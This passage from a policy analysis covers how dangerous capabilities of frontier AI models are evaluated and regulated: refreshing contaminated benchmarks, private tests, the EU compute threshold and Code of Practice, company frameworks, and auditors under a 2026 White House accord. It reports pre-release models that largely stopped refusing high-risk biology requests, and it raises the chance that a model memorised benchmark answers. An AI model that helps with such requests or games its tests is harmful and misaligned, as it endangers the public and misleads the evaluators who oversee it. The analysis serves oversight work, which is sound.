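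The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the fall from 100% to 39% doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra had memorised the older answers. But on the new questions it succeeded more than three times as often as its predecessor, a much wider gap than the old questions could show.

Evaluators therefore need a supply of new questions. If they replace the whole test at once, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones. It is better to replace part of the test each time, run some models on both versions, and use their results to put old and new scores on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index links different benchmarks in much the same way.

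Keeping questions private protects them from ending up in training text, and sometimes keeps dangerous information from attackers. Bio-Probe's unpublished results have the first advantage only until the academics publish them. But private tests are hard for outsiders to check. A company could write easy questions, or choose ones on which its model does badly, without outsiders knowing.

Publishing a description of the questions, some harmless examples and the scores of human experts partly solves this. Two or three independent evaluators could also keep the questions confidential and run the test themselves. Whoever runs it should state which hazards it leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks clearly stated their omissions.

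### What the rules require

Existing rules contain most of the parts of this design, but no single one contains them all.

| Rule | Models it applies to | Hazards it covers | Testing by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | None in particular | Not part of the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most advanced models | Four named risks and a search for others | Required, with exemptions |
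| Company frameworks | Whatever the company decides | Mostly predefined ones, such as hacking and weapons | Depends on the company |
| White House accord | Frontier models from six companies | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unprompted | An auditor or evaluator checks the controls |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This trigger is simple and hard to dispute. In a statement accompanying the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said they had expected the chapter's duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested adding criteria based on capability. A fixed threshold predictably produces more false alarms as computing gets cheaper.

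The threshold can also miss specialised models. By the usual estimate, the model that Foundation-Sec was built from took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train, a fourteenth of the threshold. Evo 2, the DNA model, took about a fifth of the threshold. It also may not count as a general-purpose model.

The Code of Practice comes closest to combining specialist tests with a search for the unexpected. An example framework that METR based on it lists four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. The framework also includes open-ended probing by experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes the Code's structured search for further risks, in which signatories consider what a model can do and other possible sources of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this search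 covers risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Companies must keep assessing and reducing risks until every one they have identified is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki says that a company can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. Companies judge this partly by comparing benchmark scores and architecture, so relying on general benchmarks could miss hazards here too. On general benchmarks, Foundation-Sec would look very similar to the Llama model that Cisco built it from. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked like a slightly better GPT-6 Astra, even though SecureBio found that it had almost stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request. The exemption is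 much safer if the comparison includes specialist tests of both ability and behaviour.

Company frameworks identify specific hazards better than a compute threshold does, because they set separate levels for each field. Under OpenAI's framework, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) rates GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking and for biology and chemistry, but below "High" for improving AI systems. Evaluators still need to test refusals as well as ability. SecureBio found that, before release, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

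The frameworks vary greatly in what they promise. Stelling and colleagues scored them on a scale based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so better frameworks were already feasible. The scores measure written commitments in 2025, not what companies do, and some companies may test more than they promise. California law requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for violating it, which gives them some reason to promise less.

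The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

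The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could therefore start work before the standards exist and report after the model is on sale.

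According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. Desai's company sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable. Checking whether a company follows its own procedures takes different expertise from judging whether a partly redirected answer about DNA is still dangerous, and one firm may not have both.

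Even a qualified auditor may have little influence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testing achieves little if the company doesn't have to act on the results. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. But the auditor's main task is to assess whether existing controls work, so an auditor could correctly report that a company's biology filter blocks what it should, even if nobody had tested whether the model helps with radiological weapons.
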